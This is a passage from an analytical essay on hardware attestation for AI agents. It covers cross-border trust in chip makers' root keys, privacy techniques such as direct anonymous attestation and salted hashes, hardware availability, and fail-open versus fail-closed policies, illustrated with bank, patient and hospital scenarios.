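Few companies hold such keys for the hardware that runs large models. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and so is Amazon, which vouches for the protected environments in its own cloud. Arm, based in Britain, designs a TEE, but the companies that manufacture the chips control the keys. TPMs come from a more varied group that includes Infineon in Germany and Nuvoton in Taiwan. Europe could therefore check how a server started without relying on an American root, but it would struggle to check a protected GPU without one. China has its own suppliers, including Hygon, which licensed a processor design from AMD and makes chips with a TEE whose certificates lead to Hygon's root.

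A company with a root key could certify a key that isn't inside a chip. Software holding that key could then sign a quote for any machine state, and the verifier would return a favourable result. A government could secretly order a chip maker to do this. There is no publicly known case, and the maker would lose its customers' trust if anyone found out, but a foreign ministry or an army can't assume it will never happen.

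A more ordinary danger is that a chip maker can withdraw its support. Verifiers need regular updates about which keys the maker has revoked and which firmware has known flaws. Intel's updates expire about a month after issue. If sanctions cut a country off from them, its existing chips would go on signing, but verifiers there would have less and less reason to trust the quotes. This is plausible, since Intel and AMD suspended sales to Russia in 2022. Dependence on American companies' checks has already caused a dispute over the EU's age-verification app.

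### An agent in Singapore and a bank in Frankfurt

Suppose a company runs a payment agent on a rented server in Singapore, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The agent instructs a bank in Frankfurt to pay a German supplier €40,000. A second company does the same from Shanghai, using a Hygon processor. Suppose also that Germany lets banks accept such instructions only with a hardware-backed record, and that Singapore and China have no such rule. Germany could treat the foreign evidence in several ways.

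It could agree to *mutual recognition*, under which each country accepts the verdicts of verifiers that the other has approved. The company in Singapore would take its evidence to a local verifier and show the verdict to the bank. RFC 9334 calls this the "passport model", because a traveller carries a document that the home authority has already checked. The bank needs to trust only the verifier's signature and doesn't have to understand AMD's certificates. Similarly, if a provider of qualified electronic signatures is on one EU member state's trusted list, every other member state has to recognise its signatures.

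The drawback is that German clients would depend on the verifier in Singapore to check the evidence properly. If it failed to compare the nonce, as Veraison's reference scheme did in Sokolov's test, the bank would see only a favourable verdict. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, an older agreement on security certificates, suggests that such trust has limits. Its members include the US, Germany and Singapore, but since 2014 they have automatically recognised most certificates only at the lower levels of testing. China isn't a member, so this model would offer little to the company in Shanghai.

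With *national lists of accepted roots*, Germany would decide for itself which chip makers to trust. The bank would forward the raw evidence to a German verifier, an arrangement that RFC 9334 calls the "background-check model". Passport chips work similarly. Each country signs its own passports, the International Civil Aviation Organization runs a shared directory of keys, and each border authority decides which keys to accept.

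The agent in Singapore would pass if AMD and NVIDIA were on Germany's list, but the one in Shanghai would fail unless Germany added Hygon. China might respond by accepting only Chinese roots, and then no machine with a single root would satisfy both countries. A company that dealt with both would have to run its agent on two sets of machines, with different supporting software and different reference values. A country could also use its list to protect domestic chip makers, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had excluded a chip for security or commercial reasons.

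A third possibility is to require *several roots at once*, so that no single company can forge the evidence. The server might need signatures from an AMD processor and an Infineon TPM, both covering the same nonce and outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that each root has a 1% chance of being corrupt and a 2% chance of being unavailable, and that the roots fail independently:

| Rule | Forged evidence could pass | An honest operator can't comply |
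|---|---|---|
| One root | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two roots | 0.01% | 4% |
| Any two of three roots | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Accepting attestations backed by any two of three hardware roots of trust looks best, because forgery requires two corrupt manufacturers and an honest operator can still comply without one of the roots. But the manufacturers aren't independent if they are all in one country. A single US government order could apply to Intel, AMD and NVIDIA at once, so the three roots should come from manufacturers under different governments.

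The signatures also have to cover the same facts. A TPM that measured only the start-up code can't confirm what a TEE reports about the model. There is also usually no second company that can vouch for the GPU, so the part of the server that runs most of the model's computation would still depend on one root. For the company in Singapore, the rule would mean more equipment and more certificates to manage, and this burden would be greatest for smaller operators.

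Finally, Germany could *specify the result and leave the method open*, so that the law wouldn't need amending each time somebody invented a better method. The law might require an operator to show, without relying on its own word, which model version and filter were running when it sent the instruction. AMD's attestation could satisfy this, and so could Hygon's if the regulator found it convincing. A zero-knowledge proof that covered both the model and the filter would need no chip maker's root.

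This leaves the regulator to judge every method an operator proposes. A large financial supervisor might manage that, but a small country's water regulator probably couldn't. Companies would also want to know in advance which methods will count, so they would wait for technical standards. The EU has tried this approach with Article 12, which names the purposes of logging and leaves the method to others, and the late standards were one reason for the postponement.

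These options can be combined. Germany's law could state the required result, a published list could give the methods and roots that automatically qualify, and a company using a different method or root could apply for approval. The AI Act now has a comparable mechanism for regulated products, which lets the Commission limit a duty under the Act where another EU product law already gives equivalent protection. Extending this mechanism to foreign evidence would be a bigger step, because the EU can change its own product laws but not Singapore's verifiers.

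### Local rules or common ones

Common rules are much cheaper for companies that work across borders. In the invented bank example, hardware proof cost £20,000 a year: £2,000 for the server and £18,000 for a verifier and staff. If the bank's agent paid suppliers in ten countries and each country required its own verifier and reference values, the annual cost would rise to £182,000, even with a single server. That is about 10 pence per payment instead of 1.1. If some countries also required their own chips, the bank would need more servers.

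Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the AI rules of the EU, the US and China as "fundamentally incompatible" and warn that governing an AI system in one country may create liability in another. This seems too pessimistic about the basic duty to keep logs, since a company that keeps its logs for a year exceeds the six-month minimum in both the EU and China. The conflict over proof is much more serious, because a company with an AMD certificate can't meet a demand for a Hygon one by keeping its logs longer.

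Evidence may also be hard to share across borders. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German association of electrical engineers, the draft international standard lets third parties see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. A verifier in a country with weaker protections might be unable to meet conditions that a German investigator could meet easily. The bank could then have a valid verdict on the machine but no access to the log that explains the payment.

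The usual objection to a strict national rule, that companies will move to a lax country, is strongest when the rule covers only servers. A company could avoid a rule for servers in Germany by moving its AI agent, which can be as simple as choosing another data centre from a cloud provider's menu, and the rule would never have covered the company in Singapore. A rule for banks in Germany is much harder to avoid, because the payment has to pass through one of them wherever the agent runs. The AI Act already reaches some foreign operators in this way, since it can apply when people in the EU use a system's output.

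Enforcing the rule at the receiving end works less well when the recipient has no reason to check, as with a scam email or a break-in. It also gives every receiving country a reason to write its own requirements, which brings back the problems of fragmentation. Some foreign companies would stop serving German customers rather than buy new hardware, and this could hurt a small country more than a large one.

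Strict local rules are easier to defend for equipment that stays in one place. A water valve in Bavaria doesn't need to satisfy a regulator in Singapore. The local authority knows which valves could flood a street, and the utility can buy from a national list of approved equipment without losing foreign business. A government might reasonably want a domestic or allied root of trust for water, electricity and defence systems, where a hostile state could have a strong motive to forge the evidence. The case is weaker for a €40,000 payment, because an intelligence agency is unlikely to risk exposing a corrupted root key to fake one.

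A domestic root protects a country against orders from a foreign government, but the country's own government can pressure a local chip maker just as easily. A citizen who wants to check what a police force's AI system did might therefore prefer a root in another country, or roots in two countries.

A shared system would be more useful for payments, travel bookings and other routine dealings between countries. The format of the evidence is the easiest part to share. RATS and the Entity Attestation Token are already open to everyone. Two countries can use the same format while accepting different roots, much as border authorities read the same type of passport chip but choose which keys to trust. The bank in Frankfurt could then at least read the evidence from Shanghai and see which root it relies on, even if Germany decided not to trust that root.

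## What attestation reveals about people and firms

An attestation quote that lets a bank in Frankfurt check a server in Singapore also reveals something about that server. This disclosure is mostly a commercial matter for a company's payment agent, but it is more personal when the machine is a patient's phone.

Suppose a health assistant runs on a patient's phone. On Monday it books an appointment at a sexual-health clinic in the patient's name. On Thursday it orders a non-prescription drug from an online pharmacy. The patient will collect the drug from a locker with a code, so the pharmacy doesn't need a name. Suppose the law requires a hardware-backed record of both actions.

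These records can disclose which device acted, whom it acted for and what it did. The clinic needs to know who is coming, and the pharmacy needs to know which drug to put in the locker. Neither needs to know which phone sent the request, only that it was genuine and running an approved assistant. The phone's identity can link the person to the drug, so it may be more sensitive than it looks.

### How a fixed key links two actions

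A TPM has a permanent key, called the endorsement key, which shows that the chip is genuine. If the phone's security chip worked the same way and signed both records with this key, the clinic would have the key next to the patient's name, and the pharmacy would have the same key next to the drug. Anyone who got hold of both records, such as a thief or a verifier that works for both businesses, could tell what the patient had ordered. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) gives this as the reason why a chip shouldn't identify itself to verifiers with its endorsement key.

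The pharmacy's record can count as personal data even without a name. The European Data Protection Board brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October, explain that a device's hardware identifier can identify the person who uses it. In one example, an advertising company receives only pseudonyms derived from people's devices. The people are still identifiable because the company can tell them apart and treat them differently. A pharmacy that recognised a returning phone and raised the price would be doing the same.

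Many servers also have fixed keys. AMD's processors sign attestation reports with a key derived from a secret unique to the chip, and a verifier can fetch the matching certificate from AMD with the chip's hardware ID, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. Microsoft's and Google's clouds use this key, while Amazon's uses one that doesn't depend on the chip's secret, according to documentation from enclaive, a confidential-computing company. One server may handle thousands of patients, so its identity reveals little about any of them. It reveals more about the operator, because a customer who collected attestation reports for a month could count the different chips and estimate how many machines the operator runs.

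Giving every chip the same key would prevent this linking, but Camenisch rules it out. Once somebody extracted the key from one chip and published it, no verifier could tell a real chip from a fake one.

### A privacy certificate authority

An early solution was to put a trusted third party between the chip and the verifier:

1. The chip generates a new attestation key.
2. It sends the public half to a privacy certificate authority and uses its permanent key to prove that the request comes from a genuine chip.
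3. The authority finds the permanent key on its list of valid chips and certifies the new key.
4. The chip signs the clinic's record with the new key, and the clinic checks the certificate.

The phone then does the same for the pharmacy with another new key. The clinic and the pharmacy see two unrelated keys, but the authority knows that both belong to one phone. If it colludes with either business, or somebody steals its records, the two keys can be linked again. The patient has to trust an organisation they probably didn't choose. Camenisch also notes the practical difficulty that the authority has to be available for every transaction and yet as secure as an ordinary certification authority, which normally works offline.

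The authority can also use what it knows to bar a chip whose permanent key has leaked, or to refuse one that asks for suspiciously many certificates. An investigator with a court order could use the authority's records to trace a dangerous order to a phone.

### Direct anonymous attestation

With direct anonymous attestation (DAA), the authority no longer takes part in each transaction. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes the scheme, which the industry group behind the TPM adopted. An issuer, such as the chip's maker, certifies a secret number *f* inside the chip without learning it. The chip can then prove that it has a certified secret without revealing the secret or the certificate. The verifier learns that some genuine chip in the group signed, but neither the verifier nor the issuer can find out which one.

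The scheme relies on proving that you know a number without revealing it. A toy version uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Say *f* is 7. The chip publishes 2⁷, which is 128 and leaves a remainder of 13. It then proves that it knows the exponent behind the 13:

1. The chip picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3.
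3. The chip computes 4 − 3 × 7 = −17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so −17 is equivalent to 5, and the chip sends 5.
4. The verifier calculates 2⁵ × 13³, which leaves 16 and so matches the chip's first message.

The answer 5 doesn't reveal the 7, because the random 4 hides it. Anyone could find *f* by trial and error with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. DAA combines several proofs like this to show that the issuer certified the same *f* that the chip is using.

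Verifiers also need a way to reject chips whose secrets have leaked. With each signature, the chip therefore publishes

N = ζ^f

where ζ is a number called the base. A verifier can calculate ζ^f for every leaked secret it knows of and refuse any chip whose N matches.

The choice of base determines who can link which actions. Suppose that the clinic's base is 2 and the pharmacy's is 3. The clinic sees N = 13 whenever this phone makes a booking, and the pharmacy sees 3⁷, which leaves 2, whenever it places an order. Each can recognise a returning phone, but with full-sized numbers they can't tell that their two values came from the same phone. If the phone picks a random base each time, neither can recognise it. If both businesses use the same base, they get the same N and can link the actions as easily as with a permanent key. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) states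 that two messages from one user are unlinkable if and only if they differ in their *basename*, the text that controls linking. So a law that only required "anonymous attestation" would permit a system in which everyone shared a base, which would leave nobody anonymous.

Random bases have a drawback too, because a verifier can't notice when one broken chip is signing for a thousand fake phones. Camenisch leaves the choice to each verifier's risk policy. If the drug has a purchase limit, the pharmacy has a good reason to recognise a returning phone. The clinic already has the patient's name, so it gains little from a random base.

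DAA still requires the patient to trust the phone's own software. The chip is slow, so the phone does part of the work and handles all of the chip's messages. Corrupt software could add an identifier to each message, though Camenisch notes that anonymity returns once somebody removes that software. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, argue that the scheme leaves too much work to the host (here, the phone) and show how corrupt administrators could exploit this to violate privacy.

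Intel used a related scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), in which a quote showed only that the processor belonged to a valid group. Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* records that the company shut down its EPID service on 2 April 2025, and that newer products support only a different type of signature. Losing group anonymity may matter little in a data centre, where few people need to hide which server they use. But lawmakers can't assume that current hardware supports it just because the technique has existed for twenty years.

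### Publishing only the verdict

An unusual set of measurements in a quote can identify a phone even if the chip's key is hidden. Suppose a million phones belong to one DAA group and run 50 versions of the firmware, 200 of the operating system and 40 of the assistant. That makes 400,000 possible combinations, or 2.5 phones for each on average. Real phones cluster around the popular versions, but a patient who rarely installs updates might have a combination that nobody else has. The clinic and the pharmacy could then match the measurements instead of the key.

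MITRE's draft framework includes a design that would help, the split verifier. An *appraiser* does the verifier's checking inside the protected environment, or right next to it, and only its signed verdict leaves. Spina and colleagues designed this for servers, where the raw evidence includes hashes of programs, lists of running processes and the layout of the operating system's memory. Keeping that evidence inside also saves bandwidth, because checking an operating system's core can mean examining gigabytes of memory.

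Attestation can reveal a firm's trade secrets. Anyone with a copy of a file can recognize its hash, though the hash doesn't reveal the contents of an unknown file. A competitor could hash every open-weight model and see whether any matches the one behind a company's health assistant. If the hash changes every Tuesday, the competitor learns the company's release schedule. An attacker could use the hash of a common program to learn that the company hasn't yet fixed a flaw in it. TRACE's records reveal some of this directly, because they have fields for the model's name and version.

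Spina and colleagues set out what each party should see. The cloud company sees evidence about the hardware and firmware, but nothing about the programs inside the TEE. The company that runs the application sees almost everything about its own system. An end user gets a summary of the firmware's state, the overall verdict, and a hardware-backed token sent through the encrypted connection. This split hides the software better than it hides the machine, because the token may still identify the chip.

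The bank or clinic now has to trust the appraiser and whoever chose its reference values. It should at least insist that the hardware evidence cover the appraiser's own code. If researchers later find a serious flaw in a firmware version, an auditor who has only a "pass" verdict can't tell whether an old record came from an affected machine. The operator could keep the raw evidence encrypted and let an auditor bound to secrecy decrypt it in a dispute.

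### Hashes and encrypted fields

A record can also hide what the assistant did by storing only a hash of the order. A hash alone is weak protection, because there are few enough possible orders to guess them all. With 10,000 drugs, 10 doses and 365 dates, there are 36.5 million combinations, and a computer making a million guesses a second could hash them all in about 37 seconds and find the match. Adding a *salt*, a long random number, to the order before hashing it stops anyone who doesn't have the salt from testing guesses. Whoever stores the salt can still test them, so the patient has to trust that person or firm.

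Encryption hides a record's contents but often leaves its metadata visible. In Figuera's scheme for receipts signed by the receiving service, the unencrypted part shows which service signed and includes a hash of the token that authorised the assistant. If the assistant used one token for both errands, the public log would show that someone had dealt with both a sexual-health clinic and a pharmacy. The clinic has seen the token, so it could find the pharmacy's receipt, though it couldn't read the contents. Using a separate token for each service would prevent this. Figuera also warns that an owner who loses the decryption key permanently loses access to all past receipts.

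### Erasing something from a log that nobody can change

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations, but an append-only log is designed so that nobody can remove anything unnoticed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addressed this conflict in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form in July. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that a single organisation creates and controls, which would include many companies' own logs. The board still expects such an organisation to assess whether it needs the chain. A public log that outsiders copy raises the same difficulties as a blockchain.

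The board won't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. It also treats personal data as personal after it has been encrypted or hashed with a salt, so a company can't avoid the law by replacing a drug's name with a string of characters.

The company can, however, keep the order and its salt in an ordinary database and put only the salted hash in the log. When it has to erase the order, it deletes both. The log still passes every check, because each entry depends on the hash before it and not on the order behind that hash. The remaining hash should no longer be linkable to the patient, provided the hash function is still sound and nobody has kept a copy of the salt. Encrypting the order in the log and later deleting the key has a similar effect, but the encrypted order stays there. The board warns that if the log exists forever, even flawless encryption will eventually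 stop protecting its contents.

A *perfectly hiding commitment* avoids that danger. In the toy arithmetic from before, the company could number the drugs and store

C = 2^m × 3^r

where *m* is the drug's number and *r* is a random number. For drug 1 with *r* = 2, C is 18. But drug 2 with *r* = 6 also gives 18, and every other drug has some *r* that does too. Once the company has deleted *m* and *r*, no amount of computing power can recover the drug from C, because C fits all of them equally well.

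The board's advice isn't entirely consistent. It prefers a commitment or a keyed hash when personal data has to go on a chain, but elsewhere it calls putting hashed personal data there inadvisable. It also doesn't accept the chain's lifetime as a default retention period, and it applies retention limits to identifiers such as a user's public key. The safest approach for the health assistant is probably to keep individual entries off public logs. Like the water company with its valve log, the maker could deposit one hash each hour with an outside party. Each hash would cover the actions of thousands of patients, so nobody could use it to single out one of them.

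A mandate changes the legal position, because a company can refuse to erase data that another law requires it to keep. The board says that any law requiring a blockchain should include provisions on how public the data may be, and that restrictions on people's rights must be proportionate and strictly defined. A clause such as "keep all records permanently" would be hard to defend under that standard. The rule should also require a signed entry giving the reason for every deletion. Otherwise an operator could destroy an embarrassing record and claim that a patient had asked for it.

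### Tying every agent to a verified person

Some engineers want records to reveal more about the person behind an agent, at least to the authorities. *The Human Root of Trust* proposes starting every chain of authority with a biometrically unique human. Zagarella's individual IETF draft, *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (2026), proposes a format for this. The argument is that keys get stolen and shared, so a record that ends at a key doesn't establish which person is accountable.

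In Zagarella's scheme, the patient would pass a biometric check, such as a face scan, when giving the assistant its authority. An issuer would then sign a statement that a live, identified person was present, and every later permission would have to refer to that statement. For riskier matters, the statement can cover several people, such as two out of three company directors. The clinic and the pharmacy would receive only an opaque reference to the patient, details of the check and whether the statement was still valid, not the biometric data. An oversight body could confirm that an order traced back to a verified person, but it would learn who only if the disclosure rules allowed it.

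The design doesn't fully meet Zagarella's aim that "accountability must not cost surveillance". If the patient authorises the assistant once for both errands, the clinic and the pharmacy receive the same statement and can link the two actions, just as they could with a fixed chip key. Zagarella relies on a unique number in each statement to prevent matching across contexts. That number prevents reuse of an old statement, but it doesn't help when two businesses hold the same one. The pharmacy also has to check whether the patient has revoked the statement. If the issuer runs the server that handles this check, it could learn where and when the assistant is active. Separate statements for each business and downloadable revocation lists would reduce both problems.

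The draft leaves the quality of the biometric check to outside certification, and the disclosure rules to whoever deploys the system. A patient would worry most about these two parts. A person can replace a stolen key but not a face, so the issuer's database would be a tempting target. In a company, the verified person might be a junior employee who clicked "approve", even though the board decided to use the agent.

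A verified identity seems unnecessary for the drug in the locker, since the pharmacy would sell the same drug to a stranger paying cash. Requiring one is easier to justify for transferring a house or changing a power station's settings, where the other side already has to know who is responsible. Zagarella makes the identity field optional in audit records, and a law should probably do the same for most uses.

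### Keeping the operator out

Attestation can also protect the patient when the phone checks the AI company's machine, instead of businesses checking the phone. If the assistant needs a large cloud model to interpret the patient's symptoms, the company that runs the model could normally read them. With *confidential inference*, the phone first requests an attestation report from the TEE that runs the model, checks the measurements, and then encrypts the symptoms so that only that TEE can decrypt them. The Confidential Computing Consortium told the UK government that this prevents cloud operators and intermediaries from reading users' prompts. A *key broker* can add a further safeguard by releasing decryption keys only to machines that pass attestation.

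Here a fixed chip key doesn't harm the patient, because it identifies the server, not the patient. The company reveals something about its software so that the patient can keep their symptoms private. But the attestation would still pass if the measured program itself saved the symptoms or sent them somewhere else, so someone the patient trusts must have read the code behind the hash. The clinic will also still see whatever the assistant sends it.

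Confidential inference makes record-keeping harder because the operator can't log symptoms it can't read. The program inside the TEE could instead write the record, encrypt it for the patient and give the operator only a salted hash. The operator could later use the hash to show that nobody had changed the record. In a dispute, the patient would decide whether to open it, unless a court ordered otherwise.

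### Who may see which field, and for how long

A privacy-scaled rule would keep the proof equally strong and vary who gets to see it. For a company's payment agent, a fixed chip key is acceptable, because it reveals nothing about anybody's private life. For an assistant on a patient's phone, the rule could look like this, with the periods as illustrations:

| Field | Who sees it when the assistant acts | Who may see it later | How long to keep it |
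|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a genuine chip | The recipient, with a key or base that no other recipient shares | An auditor, in a dispute | One year |
| The chip's permanent identity | A certificate authority, or nobody under DAA | An investigator with a court order, or nobody under DAA | 90 days |
| Measurements of the software and model | The appraiser | An auditor bound to secrecy | One year, encrypted |
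| The verdict | The recipient | An auditor | One year |
| The patient's name | The clinic, but not the pharmacy | Whoever may see the clinic's medical records | As medical law requires |
| The appointment or the drug | The business that provides it | The patient, and an auditor in a dispute | One year, then delete it with its salt |
| The hourly hash of the whole log | An outside custodian | Anyone | Indefinitely |

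The one-year period is based on the assumption that patients have a year to complain. If another law sets a longer period, the company should keep only the fields that law covers.

Separating the records makes some legitimate investigations harder. If the drug harms the patient, an investigator may want to know whether the assistant had seen the clinic's advice before ordering it. The investigator can't match the clinic's record with the pharmacy's, but the patient can, if the phone kept both. Camenisch also describes a proof that two values share a secret exponent. A chip that supported this proof could show that the clinic's 13 and the pharmacy's 2 came from one phone, without revealing the 7.

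That depends on the patient's cooperation. If a faulty assistant harmed thousands of people, investigators might need to connect records without asking each person, and a certificate authority's files would let them do this under a court order. The same files could expose every patient if somebody stole them or a government misused them. Lawmakers have to choose between these risks before the phones start signing, because nobody can trace a DAA signature to a phone afterwards.

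## Who can comply and what happens when attestation fails

A phone can sign the record of a clinic appointment only if it has a suitable chip, and the clinic can check the signature only while a verifier is running. A rule that requires hardware-backed records therefore raises the questions of whether people can get the hardware and whether a hospital or bank can keep working when the verifier is down.

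### Which machines can attest

Large models have the fewest hardware options. A confidential GPU needs a processor with its own TEE, such as a recent AMD or Intel server chip, according to *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected machines. An operator that fits new GPUs into an older server may therefore have to replace the server too. For protected containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, the H200, the B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Rubin platform also supports confidential computing. In the container set-up, all the GPUs in a machine must belong to the same protected virtual machine, so a small firm with one eight-GPU server couldn't protect one GPU for its payment agent and use the other seven for ordinary work outside that virtual machine.

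A new chip doesn't necessarily support attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation requires data-centre parts and excludes consumer Blackwell cards, even though the B200 is also a Blackwell chip. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for running models locally, doesn't support it either.

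Hobbyists, small companies and university groups often run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on machines without a GPU that can attest. They can still hash the weights. Many ordinary PCs have a TPM, which could record that hash as the model loads but wouldn't protect the running model.

Phones are better covered. Google (2017) made key attestation mandatory for new devices that ship with Android 8.0. The phone's secure hardware creates a key and signs a statement about where the key is stored, which app requested it and whether the phone started with approved software. According to Mulder's *WIA, WUA and KA explained, how a wallet proves it is genuine*, an iPhone's security chip also protects keys but doesn't give a server a certificate to prove it, so Apple's App Attest service attests to the app instead.

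Small industrial controllers, such as the one on the water valve, often have neither a TPM nor a TEE. Spina and colleagues expect to find TEEs mainly where a utility's office network connects to its machinery, for example in gateways and larger supervisory controllers. A utility could put an attesting gateway in front of an old valve controller. The gateway could prove which commands it forwarded, though not what the controller did with them.

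Many small firms could afford to rent a protected cloud server, which would close many of these gaps. Renting helps less where the internet connection is unreliable, where the nearest protected server is abroad, or where the operator chose an open-weight model to keep its data on site. A clinic in a poor country may face all three problems. If a foreign insurer accepts only attested requests, the clinic loses the insurer's service even if its own country doesn't require attestation.

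### Google's plan for the web

In May 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI). A browser would get a signed statement from the phone's operating system that its software was trustworthy, and would pass it to any website that requested it. Wiser (2023) gave the reasons in *Intent to Prototype*: fake accounts spread spam and disinformation, bots buy concert tickets before real people can, and sites already try to catch them by collecting detailed information about everybody's browser. A signed statement could replace some of that tracking.

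The danger was that sites would turn away everyone without the statement. Wiser shared this worry and suggested a "holdback", under which Chrome would sometimes withhold the statement even when the phone could supply it. A site that required the statement would then lose those visitors too. But bots could send no statement and pass as visitors whose statements had been withheld, and anti-fraud companies told Google that a holdback would make the scheme less valuable.

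Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of visitors are bots, that every bot withholds the statement, and that the holdback covers 5% of everyone else. About one in six visitors without a statement is then a bot. A site that blocks them all loses 5% of its genuine visitors to stop the bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, predicted in *WEI?* that many sites would accept that loss. It added that Google had a reason to keep the holdback small, because its advertising business earns more from clicks it can certify as human.

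Google dropped WEI in November 2023. Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) described a narrower replacement for media that plays inside Android apps.

Something similar returned in 2026 with the next version of reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. It sometimes requires visitors to scan a code with a phone, and Android phones then need a recent version of Google's Play Services (Android Authority, *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones*, 2026). A post on the forum of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, objects that this extends phone checks to Windows and Linux users (*reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*). The post acknowledges that GrapheneOS phones can currently pass with a confined copy of Google's software, but predicts that the checks will become stricter.

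### Who controls the machine

EFF objects that attestation can lock people out, and also that it stops owners from changing how their browser describes itself. They can refuse to send the description but can't alter it. Privacy tools use false descriptions to stop sites from tracking people or overcharging them. Free-software campaigners made much the same complaint in 2002 about Microsoft's Palladium project, which would have let outside companies check a PC's software before sending it films or documents.

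The complaint is much weaker for a server that spends other people's money than for a patient's phone. The company owns the server, but its clients can fairly expect to know what software is moving their funds, and an owner who could alter the attestation could hide a swapped model. EFF itself accepts that attestation might be appropriate for checking voting machines.

Once many devices can attest, companies may demand attestation where no law requires it. A statute might require it only from agents that handle clients' money, but the same equipment would let an online shop demand it from anyone who orders a book. A law that requires attestation for high-stakes uses should therefore also limit who may insist on it for everyday uses.

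### The EU's age-verification app

The EU's age verification app lets people prove that they are over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. In August 2026 a user complained on the project's GitHub page that tying these proofs to particular hardware would make open systems harder to support. A maintainer replied that "hardware-bound attestation is a requirement of this project", as Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* reports. Critics said that access to the service would depend on a few approved devices and operating systems.

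The written rules are less strict than that reply suggests. According to the EU Age Verification Solution's *Threat Model*, the app must keep its keys in secure hardware if the phone has any, but the current specification doesn't require hardware to enforce the link between a proof and a phone. The project decided that excluding older phones would be worse than accepting some copying of proofs, because a proof contains only a yes-or-no answer and lasts at most three months.

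The software approval requirement is harder to avoid. Proof issuers are supposed to give proofs only to apps on the European Commission's list, so a programmer who compiles the published code may not be able to use the resulting app. The app has no Linux version, but people on desktop Linux can scan a code with a supported phone.

The project's defenders can point to flaws found when the Commission released the app's source code in April 2026. Mulder, a technology executive writing in the documentation for another identity app, recounts that a researcher reset the PIN in under two minutes by editing a text file on the phone. More seriously, a modified app could submit a false birth date and receive a valid proof. Checking that the request came from a genuine app would have blocked this. It wouldn't stop an adult from passing the age check for a teenager beside them, and the EU acknowledges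 in its threat model that no remote check can.

Defenders of attestation still have to decide whose approval counts. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a service that checks whether an app is genuine, came from Google's store and runs on a Google-certified phone. GrapheneOS phones fail because Google hasn't certified them. Yet the GrapheneOS post says that phones without a security update for ten years can pass. If so, the check rejects some well-protected phones and accepts some poorly protected ones.

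Mulder describes a more open method. Android's key attestation reports which key the phone used to verify its operating system, and GrapheneOS publishes its keys, so a verifier can accept them without involving Google. This still excludes some people, because the owner must be able to lock the phone's start-up software again after installing the new system. /e/OS, another alternative to Google's Android, allows that on official builds for only about a dozen models.

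### A failed check and a missing one

Even an operator with the right hardware needs a plan for when attestation fails or doesn't arrive. A *fail-closed* rule blocks an action in either case, and a *fail-open* rule lets it go ahead. The two cases call for different responses, because a wrong model hash is evidence of a problem with the machine, while a missing attestation may only mean that somebody cut a cable.

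MITRE's draft framework treats missing reports much like failed attestation. Under its "dead man's switch", two reporting intervals without a report count as a failure. If the service that publishes the verdicts stops publishing, the organisation relying on them should also treat the machine as untrusted. Spina and colleagues recommend that the machine then lose the keys it needs to read its data, which makes it useless until somebody sets up a replacement. This stops an intruder from escaping detection by blocking the reports, but it also lets anyone who can block them shut the machine down.

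False alarms become more likely as checks multiply. If each GPU check wrongly fails once in a million times, a machine that checks its eight GPUs every minute makes about 4.2 million checks a year and would shut down about four times a year for no reason. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind the TPM, warns that one bad signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions, and that large AI clusters have almost no spare capacity. Operators can't solve this by ignoring the alarms because, as the paper also states, a verifier has no effect on security if its results go into a log that nobody reads.

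The dead man's switch is poorly suited to industrial equipment. A control loop is the repeating cycle in which a controller reads its sensors and adjusts the machinery. Spina and colleagues warn that gathering evidence mustn't delay the loop, and suggest fitting it around the time-critical tasks. They also advise matching the reporting interval to the cycle. If a valve controller has a one-second cycle, the switch would then cut it off after two seconds of silence, which a brief network fault could easily cause. A valve needs a longer limit and a safe way to hand over control.

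### A hospital without its verifier

Suppose a hospital uses an outside verifier and follows a strict rule based on MITRE's default settings. Its imaging model must get a favourable verdict every minute, and loses its decryption key after two minutes without one. The verifier goes down at 2 a.m., while ambulances are arriving from a motorway crash.

At 2:02 the model stops. Restarting it doesn't help, because a restarted machine has to pass a complete new check before it gets the key, and nobody can carry out that check. The radiologist can still read every scan, but no longer knows which ones the model would have marked for possible bleeding. If twelve scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the most urgent is last, the radiologist won't get to it for 55 minutes.

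Under a fail-open rule the model would keep running, and it would almost certainly be the right one, since it passed its last check minutes ago. If someone tampers with such a model once in ten years, the chance of it happening during a given three-hour outage is about 1 in 29,000. The real chance may be higher, because an intruder might disable the verifier first. But the radiologist reads every scan anyway, so a bad mark would mostly change the order of the queue, which stopping the model would certainly do.

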